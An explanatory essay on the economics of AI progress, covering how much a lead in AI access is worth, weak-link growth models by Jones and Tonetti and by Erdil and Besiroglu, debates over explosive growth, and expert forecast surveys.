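Sandberg's point about fast progress also applies to output, since the same lag leaves a larger gap when growth is faster. At 2 percent annual growth, a ten-year lag leaves the leader 22 percent ahead. At 30 percent, a lag of only nine months would produce about the same lead, and a two-year lag would produce a lead of 69 percent. The 105 days between access for Anthropic's staff and access for the public would then produce a lead of about 8 percent.

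The formula makes the strong assumptions that access to the newest technology is the only source of growth and that the leader puts each model to full use on the day it arrives. Most companies take years to reorganise around AI, so for them a three-month head start is worth far less than 8 percent. The formula also keeps the lag constant, so the leader's relative lead stays at 69 percent.

In practice the lag can grow or shrink. Suppose better models help the leader gain d extra months on its followers every year, while the followers close a share c of the existing gap by copying. The gap stops changing when the two balance:

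lag = d / c

If the leader gains two months a year and followers close half the gap each year, the lag settles at four months, which would put the leader about 9 percent ahead at 30 percent annual growth. If followers close only a tenth of the gap each year, the lag settles at twenty months, and the leader would be about 55 percent ahead at the same growth rate.

Open-weight models, published research and engineers who change jobs help AI companies copy one another faster, while secrecy, limits on distillation and chip controls slow them down. The short lag of open-weight models behind the strongest models suggests that companies have so far copied one another quickly, but mostly before access to the strongest models was restricted.

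Trade helps even countries that don't copy the technology. A hospital in Kenya can rent a model from California without knowing how to build one, and competition among developers passes much of the benefit on to customers. Some benefits also reach people who never use the model. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer. This protection spreads no faster than the repairs, and Anthropic reports that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

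An early lead lasts longest when the leader uses it to get something that only one party can have. Anthropic says that its scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of fourteen protein targets yielded strong candidates. If a company with early access patents such a molecule, a head start of a few months gives it a legal monopoly for twenty years. Similarly, an army that is first to find a flaw in an enemy's systems may need to exploit that lead only once.

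## Growth models and forecasts

The value of a two-year lead in AI depends on how fast the economy grows, and growth predictions range from 2 to 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote three of the high predictions, from Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. They recommend converting any growth rate into how much richer people would be after fifteen years.

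| Prediction | Growth per year | Income after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| American average since 1870 | 2% | 1.3 times today's |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4 to 5% | about twice |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% | 4 to 8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |
| Douglas, for the 2030s | 100% | 33,000 times |

The last column shows how much the higher rates would require over fifteen years, though possibly nobody has forecast that they will last that long. The economists Moll and Imas believe that the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it will show up in output within ten to fifteen years. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

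Clinical trials, road tests and factory reorganisations each slowed one technology or industry. Growth models can estimate how such slow steps affect a whole economy when everything else speeds up.

### The weak-link model

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case for slow growth in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026; latest version 23 November). They treat production as a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed on a farm. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

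A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch brings almost no immediate gain. The gain comes later because machines improve much faster than people do.

Machines can replace people within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. A farm that tills ten times as much soil but plants no more seed will not harvest more grain. Economists describe this with the formula

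Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, each X is how much of one task gets done, and the weights a add up to 1. If ρ (rho) is negative, output stays finite even when all tasks but one are unlimited. The same property can be expressed as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper compared with another, firms use about σ percent more of it compared with the other. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.3 in March 2026. A later version used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which makes the tasks even harder to exchange.

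Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year throughout. Computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Kurzweil calculated his date of 2045 only from how much computing the world will buy. In the weak-links model, each further doubling of computing adds less to output than the one before, unless computers also take over new tasks.

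### What Jones and Tonetti fitted it to

Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to official figures on output, labor and capital in American private business from 1950 to 2023. No official statistics show which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

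Jones and Tonetti concluded from these figures that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms kept using them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

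They call the use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. A chatbot's estimate of how much factory work was automatic in 1957 is hard to check, and an error that large seems possible.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that still need people slow it down.

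### The slow and fast scenarios

In the slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the fast one, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people was 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. The numbers have changed with each version. An early draft by Jones and Tonetti put income in the slow scenario 19 percent above its old trend by 2060, and the March version put it 13 percent above. The table uses the figures from Jones's May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

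| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year in 2040 | 2.3% | 13% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Later | 15% higher in 2060 | 23.5 times as high in 2050 |

In the slow scenario, growth reaches only about 3 percent late in the century, which would disappoint anyone expecting a Singularity. Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about the distant future, in which machines eventually do every task, never manage the last 3 percent of tasks, or get ever closer to doing them all. In the March version, the choice of assumption made no visible difference to growth for 75 years. Balsinde (2026), summarising a February talk by the two economists, reports that they hope such a delay would give humanity time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI.

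Incomes in the fast scenario imply that growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, around 2050, which is close to Kurzweil's date. In the March version, income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations stop describing an economy at that date. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, and American income per person has grown more slowly than that on average since then. If the same acceleration began in 2026 instead, explosive growth would arrive in the mid-2050s.

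A simplified formula from the March version shows how close the two scenarios are to each other. Let x be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if

(0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3% > 1

where 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks and 3 percent is the growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, the dividing line is an x of 1.75 percent. The slow scenario starts at 1.7 percent and the fast one at 4 percent. The slow scenario therefore falls just short of an eventual explosion, and a small error in measuring past automation would be enough to push it over the line. Even then the explosion would take a very long time to arrive.

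### From 2 percent to a hundredfold

Some optimists use almost the same equation and get enormous numbers. Take the simple case in which ρ is −1, so σ is 0.5. Suppose the economy consists of ten equally important tasks, each with one unit of workers and equipment. The formula then becomes

1/Y = the average of 1/X over the ten tasks

With one unit in each of ten tasks, output is 1. If nine of the tasks become free and unlimited, 1/X falls to zero for each of them, so the average of 1/X is one tenth and output is 10.

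More generally, if tasks worth a share s of current output become free and nothing else changes, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.02), an increase of about 2 percent.

Now suppose that the workers and equipment from the nine free tasks move to the tenth. It has ten units instead of one, so 1/X for that task is one tenth, the average over all ten tasks is one hundredth, and output is 100. Erdil and Besiroglu use this version. If f is the share of tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

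f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

which for f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 is 0.1^(−2), or 100. Without the movement of workers and equipment the factor is f^(1/ρ), or 10. The table shows both versions, for ρ = −1 and for ρ = −4, which corresponds to the σ of 0.2 in the later version of the weak-link model.

| Share of tasks left | ρ = −1, nothing moves | ρ = −1, everything moves | ρ = −4, nothing moves | ρ = −4, everything moves |
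|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 times | 1.04 | 1.005 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

Conversable Economist cites Jones's result that replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by only 19 percent. This figure, the 1.19 in the table, assumes that workers and machines can't move to other work. That is reasonable in the short run, since an unemployed translator can't become an electrician in a week. Over twenty years, though, young people who would have become translators can become electricians instead, so the economy should gradually get closer to the larger figure of 2.4. Jones and Tonetti use the fixed assumption only as a first illustration, and their full simulations let workers and machines move.

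Much of the remaining difference comes from ρ. Erdil and Besiroglu based their value on estimates of how easily American firms substitute capital for labor, which put σ between 0.45 and 0.87. But part of that substitution is automation of tasks, which the model treats separately from substituting one task for another. Substituting between tasks is probably harder, so the hundredfold gain looks too high. Even with ρ at −4, though, the gain is eighteenfold, far more than electricity or computers achieved in a few decades.

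Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that treating input as unlimited is only an approximation. If AI supplied nine times as much work as people do now, total input would be ten times as large, and output could rise at most tenfold even if machines did everything. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could imitate at most 100 million workers.

### How long the change takes

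A hundredfold increase produces explosive growth only if it happens quickly. If it takes T years, average growth is

100^(1/T) − 1

which gives 58 percent a year over ten years, 12 percent over forty and 6 percent over eighty. For average growth to reach 30 percent, the whole increase would have to happen within about seventeen and a half years. An eighteenfold increase would have to happen within eleven.

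The increase would also be very uneven over time. Suppose machines take over another tenth of all tasks every five years, ρ is −1 and workers move freely. Output grows by about 4 percent a year in the first five years, and by about 6 percent a year fifteen years later. Between the fortieth and forty-fifth years, the share of tasks left to workers falls from 20 to 10 percent and output quadruples, growing by 32 percent a year. A few early years of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence against a coming explosion, because the model predicts them whether or not one follows.

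Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that some tasks will take far longer to automate than others. They think automation could take thirty or forty years at most after AI begins to affect growth noticeably, and that automating the last tasks would then remove the remaining obstacles all at once. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Davidson and colleagues reached a related result in 2026, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In their model, growth can become explosive despite the slow tasks if automation advances fast enough.

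The share of tasks that cannot be automated matters just as much. If a quarter of tasks still needed people and σ were one third, output would rise eightfold. Over twenty years, that is growth of 11 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such values could prevent explosive growth, for instance if AI systems remained too unreliable to work without human supervision.

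Large harms from AI could come decades before the large gains, because weak links need not delay the harms. Jones points out that breaking a single link can be enough to do great damage. For example, someone who misuses an AI to hack the financial system does not need it to be good at anything else.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will keep control over how AI spreads. They accept that its eventual effects may be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, but argue that inventing new methods faster does little to speed up the later changes in how organisations work.

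One of their examples is a program that the hospital software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it caught were patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. A hospital can find such faults only by using a program on patients under supervision, which takes time however capable the program is.

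They make a similar point about tests of AI. Passing the bar exam shows that a model has a lawyer's knowledge of the law, but lawyers spend most of their time on work that no exam measures. They also expect people to spend more of their time directing and checking AI as it takes over more tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no year for the transformation, and in 2026 they still expected institutions to slow AI's effects. The company surveys fit their view well, since most firms had AI but few had noticed any gain in sales per employee. The main weakness of their argument is that it depends on people having to do the adapting, while their critics expect AI to do much of it.

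### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a scenario in which most of the obstacles disappear within about three years. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds an AI in early 2027 that programs better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies then do AI research, each new model speeds up work on the next, and by the end of the year the company has an AI far better than people at every intellectual task. Governments later set up special economic zones with few rules, where AI systems design robots and convert existing factories to build them.

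In AI 2027, slow adoption does not hold back progress because the crucial steps take place inside one company. OpenBrain can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. Part of this has already happened, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. But the scenario also requires AI to decide which experiments to run, which is harder to automate than writing the code for them.

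AI 2027 was published in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028. In December 2025, a revised model from Kokotajlo's group put fully automated programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence at around 2034. In the year since, the best models have improved faster than the earlier trend, which is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates.

Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, has also argued that institutions slow adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor think, because doctors, lawyers and officials often consult a chatbot whether or not their employer has approved one. He is right about individuals, but a doctor who privately asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has not changed how the hospital works.

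In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until a much stronger kind of AI exists, and that an AI able to do essentially everything people do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagreed mainly about whether such an AI is close.

### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

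Optimists have a strong reply to the weak-link model. In March, Coey (2026) argued in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out digital workers. Human labor is scarce because a worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has the hardware. The model also spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, although companies would earn the most by aiming their research at the tasks that hold them back. And it does not distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it cannot describe an AI that improves itself.

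Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap digital workers would have to be. Let s be the share of output that society saves and invests, and c the cost of an AI that does as much work as one person. Even without any new inventions, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If society saves 20 percent of its output, the limit is about $15,000, which happens to match the estimated cost of enough hardware to imitate a brain at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But if imitating a brain takes ten times as much computing, the hardware would cost $150,000, and society would have to save everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years.

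Robots matter because digital workers cannot care for a patient or repair a roof. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, how easily one task can substitute for another hardly matters, because the remaining bottlenecks will be inputs such as energy, not human labor. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that humanity could increase its energy use about a thousandfold before matching the energy of the sunlight that hits the Earth.

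But approaching those limits takes time. Developers already wait years for grid connections and transformers, and a robot factory would need both. China, perhaps the best example of very fast, large-scale building, had economic growth of about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 percent plausible because it is only twice China's best rate and AI could help with the building. That rate may still be hard to reach, since China was mostly copying machines and methods that other countries had already developed.

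*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several bottlenecks within AI research itself. AI agents may lack the "taste" to choose good research questions, in which case human researchers would remain scarce. Companies also need computing power to run experiments, and more computing power and data to train the next model. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had only enough chips to run a thousand experiments. They could find ways to learn more from each experiment, but nobody has shown that this would fully make up for the shortage.

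Moll and Imas add an economic reason for doubt. When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less to total growth. They spend the money instead on things still scarce, such as land, or on services they want from a human. Firms also invest in producing more only if they expect buyers for the extra output. Cyberattacks using AI could destroy some of the gains.

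The optimists' reply is strongest for research done on a computer and weakest for physical work, where even a capable AI needs robots and power stations that somebody has to build first. If general-purpose robots arrive by 2030, most of the case for a delay of many decades fails. If they take until the 2040s, the weak-link model could be roughly right about the next twenty years, even if companies already have superhuman AI programmers.

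### What experts expect

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do differ from forecasts of what it will change, and a survey can cover the two separately. The best-known example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, though it predates most of the progress described here. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the 2023 results with those of a similar survey a year earlier.

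| Milestone | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 50% chance by, in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so taken literally, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption" for both, so the gap should not include an allowance for slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless interpret it that way, and write that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability.

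The wording probably explains much of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a judge or a priest is likely to choose a later year than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Different respondents answered the two questions, so none of them had to reconcile the two dates.

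A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. The survey asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a 50 percent chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. People tend to give later forecasts when asked the second way. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, as much as the forecast for the first milestone changed between 2022 and 2023. The 69-year gap is therefore not evidence of how long companies will take to use capable AI.

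In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. For example, two economists who agree that AI will match the best professionals by 2035 may still disagree about whether growth will then be 3 percent or 30 percent.
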